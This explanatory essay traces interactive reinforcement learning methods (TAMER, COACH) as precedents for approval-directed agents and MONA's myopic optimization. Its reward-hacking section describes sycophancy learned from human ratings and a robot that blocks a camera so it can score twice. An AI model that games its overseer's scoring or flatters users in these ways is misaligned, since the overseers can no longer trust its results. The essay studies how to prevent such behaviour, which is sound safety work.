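# Interactive reinforcement learning as a precedent for approval-directed agents and myopic optimization

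## Three ways of training an agent on someone's judgement

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person called the trainer teaches a computer program or robot by watching it act and signalling, as it does so, whether its behaviour is good or bad. The signal can be a key press, a spoken "yes" or "no", or anything else that software can turn into a number. From about 2008, researchers used the method to teach agents to play Tetris, balance poles and control robots.

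Two later proposals come from research on AI safety. In 2014 Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents, which at every step take the action they expect an overseer to rate highest. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which trains each action only on its own rating. The overseer is meant to include the action's expected later usefulness in that rating.

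All of these methods can pair a short-sighted learner with a far-sighted judge. The people who built the early systems did this because it made agents easier to teach, whereas the safety researchers want to stop a very capable agent from learning harmful plans that its overseer would not recognise as harmful. Experimenters have been testing methods closely related to the safety proposal since 2008, but mostly on small tasks, and it is not obvious how much evidence their results provide about the proposal.

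### A robot in a maze

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, asked people to teach a simulated robot to walk to a goal. The robot moves on a grid of 30 cells with walls between some of them, and the shortest route to the goal takes 19 moves. About every 800 milliseconds it moves up, down, left or right; a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The trainer watches on a screen and presses one key to give +1 or another to give −1. The researchers told trainers that pressing faster made the feedback stronger, but did not tell them the keys' numeric values.

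Reinforcement learning has standard terms for this. The *state*, s, is the cell the robot is in, and the *action*, a, is the move it makes. A *policy*, π, is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it can be deterministic or probabilistic. A *step* is the unit of behaviour that receives one rating, which is one move for this robot but perhaps a whole turn of dialogue for an agent built on a language model. The *reward*, R, is the number that training attaches to a step, which in the maze comes from the trainer's key presses.

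The *return*, G, is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of the field, write it as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

At γ = 0 every term after the first vanishes, and the agent is *myopic*, meaning that only the reward for the present step counts. At γ = 1 a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as the next one. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, a robot taking the shortest route from the start collects it on its nineteenth move, so its return is γ¹⁸. This is about 0.83 for γ = 0.99, about 0.15 for γ = 0.9, and 0 for γ = 0. A myopic robot at the start therefore has no reason to prefer one direction to another.

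Two more quantities describe how good a situation is. V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy after that. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose that every move gives the robot a reward of −1, that γ = 1, and that at some junction the robot turns right half the time and goes up the other half. If it expects a return of −10 from turning right and −14 from going up, then V is −12, the advantage of turning right is +2, and the advantage of going up is −2. If the robot then learns to turn right every time and nothing else changes, V rises to −10 and the advantage of turning right falls to zero, even though the expected return from turning right is still −10. A trainer who says "good!"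 might mean that the move was worth something in itself (reward), that it leads somewhere good (return), or that it is better than what the robot usually does (advantage). An algorithm that learns from her feedback has to treat it as one of these three.

### Where the looking ahead happens

A robot that reliably reaches the goal makes its first move as if it had taken the nineteenth into account. In a post about their paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of such foresight, which they call "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". Most of the comparison between the older and newer work depends on this distinction.

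Foresight-via-optimization comes from adding up rewards. In the example with a single reward at the goal and γ = 0.99, a standard procedure called value iteration sweeps over the cells, setting each cell's value to the highest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the next cell's value. After one sweep, only the cells beside the goal have a value above zero. After two, their neighbours have a value of 0.99. After nineteen, the values have spread back to the start, and the robot can follow increasing values towards the goal without anyone having had to know the route. Farquhar and colleagues see this as the source of most of reinforcement learning's power.

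In foresight-via-reward, γ is 0 and a human trainer rates each move by pressing a key. If she can see on her screen that a corridor is a dead end, she presses the minus key as the robot turns into it. The robot learns only which move earns the best rating in each cell, yet it still reaches the goal because she looked ahead when rating its moves. Her rating is an *approval* as the safety literature uses the word, meaning a judgement of a single action that may include its expected later effects.

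A robot of the second kind can only be as far-sighted as its trainer. Knox and Stone count this as a drawback. With γ = 0, they point out, feedback can convey which move to make in which place but not what the task is for, and the trainer has to micromanage. A far-sighted agent that knows the goal could find a shorter route than any the trainer knows, or work out a detour when something blocks the usual one. Farquhar and colleagues take much the same limit to be the attraction. If a person's prediction is the only source of foresight, training gives the agent no incentive to adopt plans that the person cannot follow. (They add that such an agent need not act as a human would: it could work faster and at larger scale, or propose something new and explain why it should work.)

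The distinction is less clear in practice than in the maze. A discount factor of 0.7 mixes the optimizer's foresight with the rater's. Imitation can also produce plan-like behaviour without either, as when a language model trained only to predict the next word writes a coherent paragraph. Still, it makes sense to ask how much of any agent's planning came from the optimizer and how much from the rater.

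### Reward hacking

The reason to want less foresight from the optimizer is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way that its designers would not want if they understood what it was doing. This happens because of a gap between what people want and what they have specified. Knox and Stone similarly distinguish the task objective, which the trainer has in mind, from the learning objective, which the designer gives to the algorithm. An agent can do very well on the learning objective and badly on the task, as when the robot in their maze does not reach the goal.

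Human judges can reward the wrong behaviour, just as a hand-written reward can. Language models trained on human ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they would like to hear, because the raters reward it. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as *single-step reward hacking*, in which a single undesired action earns a high rating. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent follows an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps to work. In their example, a robot should push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the session once it detects the block going in. If the robot first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can then score twice.

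Blocking the camera earns no reward in itself, but it lets the robot earn extra points later. With γ close to 1, training credits the move with those later points, so the robot learns to block the camera. With γ = 0, training credits the move only with its own rating, so the robot learns it only if someone rates camera-blocking highly. No choice of γ removes the incentive to give a flattering answer, because that answer is rewarded immediately.

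Developers mostly handle reward hacking by changing the reward when they notice bad behaviour, which works only as long as they notice it. Farquhar and colleagues recall a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. This was harmless in Go because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is only roughly right, a move that no expert understands could be a discovery or an exploitation of a flaw in the scoring, and people may fail to tell which, or even to realise that they should ask.

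### From key presses to MONA

Researchers trained agents on live human reward before anyone proposed doing so myopically. By 2006, Isbell and colleagues had trained Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, on rewards from users there. In 2008, Thomaz and Breazeal taught an agent to work in a simulated kitchen. Both groups used fairly standard reinforcement learning, treating the human signal as a reward to add up over time.

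The agent in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes whichever action has the highest prediction for the present step, without adding up predicted feedback over future steps. The rationale is that the trainer already weighs long-term consequences when giving feedback. This is an assumption about trainers, and the paper's experiment, in which people taught agents to play Tetris, did not measure it directly. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) adds a practical reason for the design. An ordinary learner that receives a reward at the end of a task must work out which of its many earlier actions deserve the credit. An attentive trainer avoids most of this problem by responding within moments of the behaviour being judged.

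In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as a way to make AI safer. In 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues published COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as something like an advantage, a measure of how an action compares with the agent's current behaviour. The same year Christiano and other colleagues published a method in which people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and the agent learns a reward from those comparisons. Unlike TAMER, the agent maximizes the long-run sum of that reward. The method became a foundation for how developers now train language models on human feedback. Christiano thus proposed one-step approval for safety and also helped develop a leading method for optimizing human judgements over many steps.

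Google DeepMind released *MONA* on 22 January 2025, and Farquhar, David Lindner and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed version at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Lindner explained the scheme on the podcast AXRP in June 2025. The ordinary part of the reward is based mostly on outcomes, so it will often be zero for an intermediate action such as a plan. The approval part is meant to reflect that action's long-term value.

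### What MONA's authors say about the older work

The MONA paper does not support reading this chronology as a line of influence, at least for TAMER and COACH. Farquhar and colleagues discuss research on human feedback in two sentences of their related work. They cite MacGlashan and colleagues for the finding that feedback often contains foresight, a 2024 paper by Knox and others for modelling it as an advantage function, and a 2012 paper by Knox and Stone for optimizing it myopically. They write that these findings are "complementary" to their own but do not focus on reward hacking. They also thank Knox for comments on a draft, so the two groups were in contact, but this does not show that one idea came from the other.

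Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a closer tie to Christiano. They say his approval-directed agents set out a similar conceptual target, which MONA turns into a formal objective that people can test. In their post, they also say the term "non-myopic approval" draws on his proposals.

Interactive reinforcement learning is a precedent for MONA in that it is a similar design with its own evidence. Whether that evidence bears on safety depends on questions that neither group of researchers tried to settle.

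One question is whether the foresight in people's feedback carries over to language-model agents. A trainer who watches a robot in a 30-cell maze can look ahead easily because she sees every route at once, while the overseer of a language-model agent has to predict consequences she can't see. How to construct approval is still an open problem for MONA itself. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) centers its reproduction of the camera experiment on this problem, particularly on how far approval may depend on the outcomes an agent achieves.

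Short horizons may solve the same problem in both cases, or two different ones. Knox and Stone came to favour them for tasks like the maze because trainers give more praise than blame, so a far-sighted agent can earn more reward by collecting praise than by finishing. Farquhar and colleagues favour them because a far-sighted agent can set up its own later rewards.

In the early experiments, the tasks were short, and the trainer paid attention throughout and generally understood the task better than the agent did. These conditions may not hold for MONA, which is intended for agents whose plans experts cannot follow, on tasks too long for a person to watch and give feedback throughout.

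## TAMER: predicting a trainer's feedback and acting on it one step at a time

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the trainer's signals are the agent's only source of evaluation, so an agent learning Tetris never learns from the score. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal) divides the method into three modules. A credit assigner estimates which actions the trainer was evaluating with a key press, a supervised learner fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback, and an action selector chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

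### Which action was the key press about?

A person needs time to see what the agent did, judge it and press a key. This delay hardly matters if the agent acts every few seconds, but an agent that acts several times a second will have taken other actions by the time the press arrives. Knox and Stone model the trainer's delay with a probability density f, which they set to zero below 0.2 seconds because psychological studies of response times suggest that people cannot react faster.

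Suppose that a step began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₀ seconds before it. Its share of the credit is

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₀ to t₁

Each recent step's share is the probability that the press was about that step, assuming it was about exactly one. The shares therefore add up to 1.

As an example, steps might last 0.1 seconds, with a delay equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, the window that Knox and colleagues used for a robot called Nexi. The density inside the window is 1/0.6 per second, so a step wholly inside it gets 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. If the trainer presses just as a step ends, the two latest steps and any older than the latest eight get nothing, while the six in between get one sixth each. A press worth +1 therefore adds about 0.17 to each of those six. If she presses halfway through a step, the window covers five whole steps, which get a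 sixth each, and half a step at either end, which gets a twelfth.

In later versions of TAMER, a step's label is the sum of its shares from every press. If the trainer presses plus again 0.3 seconds after the first press, three steps fall inside both windows, and each ends up with a label of one third. Because the shares add up, pressing faster in the maze made the feedback stronger.

The method is crude, since at most one of those six steps was the one she meant. If the robot changed direction in the middle of the window, half the credit goes to the wrong action. Over many presses these errors should mostly average out, as long as the program's record of what the robot was doing, and when, matches what the trainer saw. On Nexi the two sometimes differed. The robot needed time to accelerate after each change of action, so the trainer could still be watching the end of a turn after the program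 had recorded the start of a forward move. Knox and colleagues made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds so that she could see which one she was rating. They also added an alarm for when the motion-tracking cameras lost track of the object that the robot was learning to respond to. Nearly all the failed training sessions came from these kinds of mismatch.

### Learning to predict the feedback

Write R_H(s, a) for the reward the trainer would give for action a in state s, and R̂_H(s, a) for the model's estimate of it. TAMER does not prescribe a type of model, and a later version, Deep TAMER, uses a deep neural network. In their 2009 paper Knox and Stone used a linear one, which describes the state and action by a list of numbers, the features f, and multiplies each by a learned weight. When the trainer gives a signal h, the weights change by

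w ← w + α(h − w·f) f

where α is a small step size. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, and the weights move so that the prediction for those features comes out a little higher next time. If she gives no signal, the weights stay as they are. She may be satisfied, or she may have stopped paying attention, and the program has no means of telling which.

For Tetris, Knox and Stone described each possible placement of a piece by how it would change 22 features of the board, including the heights of the columns and the number of holes (empty cells with a block above them). When the trainer gives a minus to a placement that creates a hole, the model predicts lower feedback for other hole-making placements too, including on boards she has never seen. Without this generalization, she would have to rate placements on too many boards for the method to be useful.

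The model's predictions can be inaccurate as long as they put the actions available in each state in the right order. If the trainer would give +1 for going left and −1 for going right, and the model predicts 0.3 and 0.1, the agent still goes left. This helps explain how a short session with small weight changes can be enough.

Most reinforcement learning agents sometimes try random actions to find out whether something better exists. Knox and Stone found that they could leave this out because the trainer can get the agent to try something else. She keeps giving negative feedback until the agent's predicted feedback for the unwanted action drops below its prediction for another action, and the agent then tries that one. Knox and Stone make an exception for actions that the trainer does not know about or cannot evaluate, which the agent would need some other reason to explore.

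### Why a model of feedback is also a value function

For an agent that does add up future feedback, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = R_H(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The first term is the feedback for this step, and the second is the value of everything after it. At γ = 0 the second term disappears, leaving

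Q(s, a) = R_H(s, a)

If the return counts only the trainer's feedback on the current action, a model of that feedback is an action-value function, so the action with the highest predicted feedback also has the highest predicted return.

Setting γ to zero turns the problem into supervised learning, because Q(s, a) is trained to match the label that the trainer supplied. With γ above zero, the target also depends on other values of Q, which are estimates that shift as the agent learns. Knox and Stone call maximizing a myopic objective "profoundly easier" than maximizing a far-sighted one.

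The two kinds of algorithm differ little in code. On a supplementary page to the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates Q from experience, into TAMER. The programmer sets γ to 0, makes the agent always take the top-valued action, replaces the environment's reward with the trainer's signal, and skips the update when there is no signal. She also turns off the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier steps, and probably lowers the step size.

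The equality of Q and R_H follows from algebra, so it holds whatever the trainer means by her key presses. If she rated each move only by its immediate result, the agent would still learn her ratings accurately, but it would choose moves with good immediate results even when they led to dead ends. TAMER therefore also depends on the assumption that trainers look ahead. Alkoby, Rath and Stone state this more precisely in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, writing that people give feedback on "the return, rather than the reward".

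If a trainer's feedback on an action already reflects its later consequences, an agent that adds up future feedback counts those consequences twice. For example, positive feedback for entering the correct corridor already reflects the good moves that will follow, and a far-sighted agent would add the feedback for those moves to it.

I would be too quick, though, to conclude that feedback simply is a return.

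Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same action earns less praise later. They had not tested this, but they chose learning methods that can adapt to changing feedback. The return from a good action normally rises or stays the same as the agent gets better at what comes next. Feedback that shrinks with progress therefore looks more like an advantage, which is how MacGlashan and colleagues later treated it in COACH. Knox and Stone also left open how TAMER would have to change for tasks in which the trainer cannot see some of the agent's behaviour, or in which the results of that behaviour come late.

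### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people trained Tetris agents for the first experiments, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. The researchers estimated about 15 minutes for the real session of ten games, after about 10 minutes of practice for the people without a computer science background and as little as 5 for the others. While one piece fell, they could rate the placement of the previous one, so the program had no need to spread the credit. Knox and Stone counted each person's third run and compared the results with published figures for agents that learned from the game itself:

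| Method | Mean lines cleared at game 3 | Mean lines cleared at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines. TAMER's early lead is also a little smaller than the table suggests. Knox and Stone mention a rejected version of the relational learner that cleared about 42 lines in its third game, although it had lost the skill by the fifth.

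The experiment doesn't show whether short-sightedness caused the low peak. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent would not get any better. Based on an informal analysis, Knox and Stone suspected that the peak was low because the program updated its weights in small steps of constant size, which had also limited far-sighted learners such as Sarsa on this game. They also thought a linear model of these features might be able to express an excellent policy but not an accurate model of reward.

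Mountain car is a simpler task with much faster steps. A car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach the top of the right-hand one, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gain momentum. About every 150 milliseconds, the agent chooses whether to accelerate left, right or not at all. With a delay window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, each step that falls entirely within the window gets 0.375 of the credit for a press.

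Nineteen people trained the car in three runs of 20 attempts each, and Knox and Stone treated the first run as practice. They compared the TAMER agents with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than the first version throughout. They beat the second version for the first five attempts and then roughly matched it. Agents taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

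Mountain car also gives some indirect support to the assumption about trainers' foresight. The right move sometimes takes the car away from the goal. A one-step agent is unlikely to learn such a move unless the feedback favours it, so the successful trainers were probably rating moves by their later consequences. However, the trainers who were students or researchers in artificial intelligence had help, because their instructions told them to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of a near-optimal strategy.

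TAMER agents again learned quickly but reached a lower peak score in a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that TAMER agents trained by the first author reached 120 points in 12 attempts. An ordinary Sarsa agent needed about 500 attempts to do similarly well. A more elaborate Sarsa agent took about 50 attempts to reach that level, but after 300 it scored 149.48, close to the best possible. Speed mattered more to Li and colleagues because they wanted museum visitors to train agents in sessions of at most 15 minutes.

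### The cost of rating every move

Suppose the maze robot gets −1 for every move except the one that reaches the goal, which gets 0. This reward fully describes the task for an agent with γ = 1, because the shortest route has the highest total. It is almost useless to an agent with γ = 0, since all four moves earn the same −1 in every cell that is not next to the goal. To teach that agent the 19-move route, the trainer has to rate the right move highest in each of 19 cells.

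Knox and Stone expect this micromanagement from a trainer whose feedback can encode a policy but not a goal. Generalization reduces the number of key presses, but it does not give the agent a goal. If the rules of Tetris changed so that holes did no harm, an agent trained to avoid them would keep avoiding them until a person taught it otherwise.

For some tasks, the trainer wants to convey only a policy. Knox and colleagues taught Nexi five behaviours by changing only the feedback and how the trainer moved the object. One behaviour, turning from side to side like a child having a tantrum whenever a toy is out of reach, would be awkward to describe as a goal. But each behaviour needed its own training session, and even teaching the robot to approach the object and stop in front of it took 27.3 minutes of active training. Knox, who knew exactly how the algorithm worked, was the trainer in every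 case.

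## COACH: feedback that compares an action with the agent's current behaviour

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers' standards rise over time, but had not tested this. Several groups had seen trainers give less feedback as a session went on, which could reflect rising standards or just tiredness. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) looked for cases where people praised a step by one learner and punished the same step by another, which tiredness could not explain.

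### The same step by three dogs

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. After every move, the trainer set a slider labelled with praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers converted the slider's position to a number from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

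The researchers told participants that earlier training had made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walks straight through the green cells. An alright dog avoids them but takes a detour that starts with a move to the left. A good dog takes the shortest route that avoids green. Each person watched and rated three walks from the same starting cell. In the first two, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the person's group. In the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback its trainer had given. The researchers then compared how the groups rated the first step of that third walk, which was the same move from the same cell in every group.

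| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean rating of the test step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People rated this step higher when the dog had behaved badly before. The dog had moved only one cell and nothing good or bad had happened yet, so the differences in ratings must come from what people expected it to do next or from what they had seen it do before. A trainer who rated only the move itself, or compared it with the ideal route, would have no reason to treat the groups differently. A trainer who reported the return she expected from this dog would, if anything, rate the step lower after bad behaviour, because a dog that has twice walked through green may do so again.

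The ratings change sign as an advantage predicts, because going around the green cells is better than what a bad dog usually does and worse than what a good dog usually does. The sizes of the ratings fit less well. An alright dog always takes this step, so the step's advantage is zero, yet people gave it −18.3 on average. The good dog's lapse should have drawn the harshest ratings, but they were slightly milder than the alright dog's, and the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps some trainers of alright dogs had already punished the detour twice and were annoyed that the dog took no notice. The ratings also varied widely within each group, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. Their experiment is good evidence for *policy-dependent feedback*, meaning feedback on an action that changes with how well the agent has been behaving, but weaker evidence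 that people's ratings follow the formula for an advantage.

### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

The advantage is also attractive because it resembles the feedback that behaviour analysts recommend. They teach trainers to praise a good action less once the learner has adopted it, and to give stronger feedback for bigger changes. They also recommend rewarding a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishing it once the learner usually does better. MacGlashan and colleagues show that this last recommendation, though it sounds inconsistent, follows from the definition of the advantage.

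For example, a robot might stand at a junction with three exits, with expected returns of −10, −12 and −14. While it nearly always takes the worst exit, V is about −14, so the middle exit has an advantage of about +2. Once it nearly always takes the best exit, V is about −10, so the middle exit has an advantage of about −2. The middle exit's advantage has fallen because the robot's usual behaviour has improved, even though the exit's expected return is still −12.

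Many reinforcement learning algorithms already use advantages internally. In an *actor-critic* algorithm, the actor is a policy with adjustable parameters θ, and the critic is a running estimate of V. After each step the algorithm computes

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. This number is positive if the step turned out better than the critic's estimate, and if that estimate is accurate, δ equals the advantage on average. If the trainer's key presses are already advantages, the algorithm doesn't need a critic. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, puts the trainer's signal f in the place of δ:

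Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is a step size and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from becoming more likely merely because the agent takes them more often.

At the junction from the first section, where the robot turns right or goes up with equal probability, turning right has an advantage of +2. With a step size of 0.05 and the standard softmax policy that MacGlashan and colleagues used in their simulations, a signal of +2 after a right turn raises the probability of turning right from 50% to about 52.5%. A signal of −2 after going up has the same effect.

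COACH provably converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals Q on average, or Q minus any amount that depends only on the state. The advantage, Q minus V, qualifies because V depends only on the state. To give exactly this feedback, the trainer would need to "peer inside" the agent to know its policy. In practice she estimates the policy by watching the agent act.

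### Five behaviours and a lesson undone

To test COACH outside simulation, MacGlashan and colleagues taught five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it drove forward or backward, rotated left or right, or did nothing. The only trainer, one of the co-authors, gave signals of +1, +4 or −1 with a games controller. The researchers had designed the robot's visual features by hand around two objects, a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. A later version, Deep COACH, learns from raw pixels.

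The robot learned to follow the ball, to keep a moderate distance from it, and to hide from it by backing or turning away. It also learned to alternate between the ball and the cylinder, and to drive to the cylinder. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time to check that it worked. To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the trainer used a lure, as animal trainers do. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave +4 for the whole performance. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

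TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours on the same robot but not the two that the trainer had assembled from parts. It also tended to lose earlier behaviours when the trainer taught new ones, and one training sequence reliably caused this. The researchers wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive forward with only the cylinder in view. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

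TAMER treats each feedback signal as a sample of the number it has to predict. If its model predicts 3 for staying and 2 for driving forward, a single +1 for staying is an error of −2, and the update might lower the prediction for staying to 1.8, below the one for driving forward. In COACH, any positive signal for staying makes staying more likely, and a signal of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

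The comparison was somewhat unfair to TAMER, because the trainer deliberately gave less praise as behaviour improved, and TAMER works best when the same action keeps earning the same rating. A trainer who kept praising at full strength might not have had the problem. But the dog experiment suggests that people don't naturally rate that way, and a method for ordinary users has to cope with the feedback they give. The study had only one trainer, an expert, so it doesn't show how well ordinary users could train a robot with COACH.

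### How far back one press reaches

The update above changes the policy only for the action that the trainer is rating. The version that ran on the TurtleBot, Real-time COACH, does more. It keeps an *eligibility trace*, e, a fading record of recent actions, and applies each signal to the whole record:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α f e

So an action taken k steps earlier gets λᵏ times the feedback. An action's total credit is its own feedback, plus λ times the next step's, plus λ² times the one after, and so on. This is the formula for a return, with λ in place of γ.

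MacGlashan and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for signals of +1 and −1. At 33 milliseconds a step, an action keeps about 21% of its weight after one second. For +4 they used λ = 0.9999, which leaves about 83% after one minute and 70% after two. No behaviour took two minutes to train, so a single +4 rewarded nearly everything the robot had done since training began. This is how the lure worked, and the researchers say TAMER failed at it because it lacked such a mechanism.

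The traces partly compensate for slow human reactions. Real-time COACH also shifts each signal back by six steps, about 0.2 seconds, and the shorter trace helps cover the rest of the delay. TAMER's credit shares serve the same purpose but add up to 1, whereas the weights in a long trace add up to 20 with λ = 0.95 and to 10,000 with λ = 0.9999. No plausible reaction time explains a total of 10,000.

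COACH as it ran on the robot is therefore a poor precedent for myopic training. With λ = 0.9999, a robot that blocked a camera and then fooled its trainer into giving +4 a minute later would learn to block the camera, which myopic optimization is meant to prevent. COACH is a better precedent for the far-sighted judge that is paired with the myopic agent.

If every signal is an exact advantage, adding up later feedback through the trace makes learning noisier but does not change its average direction. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that the later signals then average to zero. At the two-exit junction, the robot gets +2 half the time and −2 the other half, and the same cancellation happens in every state, however the robot got there. Real trainers probably do not meet this condition, since people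 gave the alright dogs −18.3 where an exact advantage would have been zero.

### Which learner suits which feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested COACH with λ = 0, which uses only the feedback on the latest action. The task was an 8 by 5 grid, with a goal worth +5 at the far end of a row and cells worth −1 in between. A program supplied the feedback, so the results concern the algorithms and not people. The researchers compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard far-sighted algorithm, and ran each combination 99 times.

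When the feedback was the reward for each step, Q-learning did well, TAMER could fail to learn, and one-step COACH did poorly. With λ raised to 0.9, COACH reached reasonable behaviour, but more slowly than Q-learning. When the program gave +1 for each move that matched the best policy, the one-step learners did well and Q-learning failed. When the feedback was each action's exact advantage, COACH did best and TAMER started very badly. After 100 episodes, 29% of TAMER runs still had not improved, and 14% of Q-learning runs were still doing badly.

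Shah and colleagues looked for one algorithm that would work with all three kinds of feedback, since nobody knows which kind a trainer will give. Their variant, E-COACH, starts a new trace for each episode, does not let it fade, and multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges under each kind of feedback. They argue that the original COACH can settle on the wrong policy because it lacks the γᵗ factor. In their example, an agent can go left to collect a reward of 4 and later one of 10, or go right to collect 10 immediately. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but an agent that ignores the discount will go left whatever the value of γ.

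| Algorithm | Reward for the step alone | Match with the trainer's target policy | Advantage over current behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Does poorly | Works, given enough exploration | No proof; unreliable in simulations |
| COACH with λ = 0 | Does poorly | Works | Works best in simulation |
| E-COACH | Proven to converge | Proven for feedback that never ends | Proven to converge |
| Q-learning | Proven to converge | Works if feedback never ends | No proof; mixed results |

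The qualification about endings matters for real tasks. To show that the target policy earns the most feedback, Shah and colleagues add up the feedback from an infinite series of correct moves. In the 8-by-5 grid, though, the episode ends at the goal, so an agent that follows the best route collects less than 14 points. An agent that steps forward and back forever gets +1 on every second move, which is worth about 50 points at γ = 0.99.

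The results most relevant to MONA are those for one-step COACH, which learned well when the ratings already accounted for later steps and poorly when they did not. E-COACH has broader guarantees, but only because it credits each signal to every earlier action in the episode, which MONA rules out. Shah and colleagues add, citing behavioural experiments, that people do not usually give one-step rewards. If so, trainers rarely give the kind of feedback for which a far-sighted learner is most needed.

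### Improvement over what?

Farquhar and colleagues define MONA's approval term as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improved future prospects. This resembles an advantage, but an advantage depends on the agent's current policy both through the baseline V and through Q, which includes a forecast of what the agent will do after this step. An overseer could ignore the current policy in either place, and the effect would depend on which.

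Ignoring it in the baseline is mostly harmless. At the junction with three exits, the best exit ranks highest whether the overseer measures from −14 or from −10, as long as she uses the same baseline for all three. Problems arise when the baseline changes and the learner has no record of the change. Suppose she rates the middle exit +2 while the robot still favours the worst one, and later rates the best exit 0 because the robot now takes it every time. A model trained on both ratings, without a record of the robot's behaviour at the time of each, would rank the middle exit above the best one. This could happen to anyone who collects approval from people over the course of training and fits a fixed model to it, unless the overseer rates against a constant standard.

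The forecast is harder to get right. Farquhar and colleagues analyse the case where approval equals the value of continuing under a fixed policy, such as an expert's. They prove that a perfectly optimized MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert, and that it is optimal if the expert is. If the expert is imperfect, the agent improves on her by one step, because it picks the action that would be best if she took over afterwards. She may also misjudge an agent whose abilities differ from hers. For example, if she approves a shortcut because she could manage the difficult turn at the end, an agent that hasn't learned the turn will fail there. She will also steer the agent away from a good route if it includes a turn that the agent can manage but she can't.

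An overseer removes that ceiling if she keeps updating her forecast to match the agent. Choosing the action with the highest advantage improves any policy that is not yet optimal, and each improved policy becomes the starting point for the next improvement. This is a standard method called policy iteration. In small problems it reaches the same optimum as far-sighted learning, even though the agent looks only one step ahead in each update.

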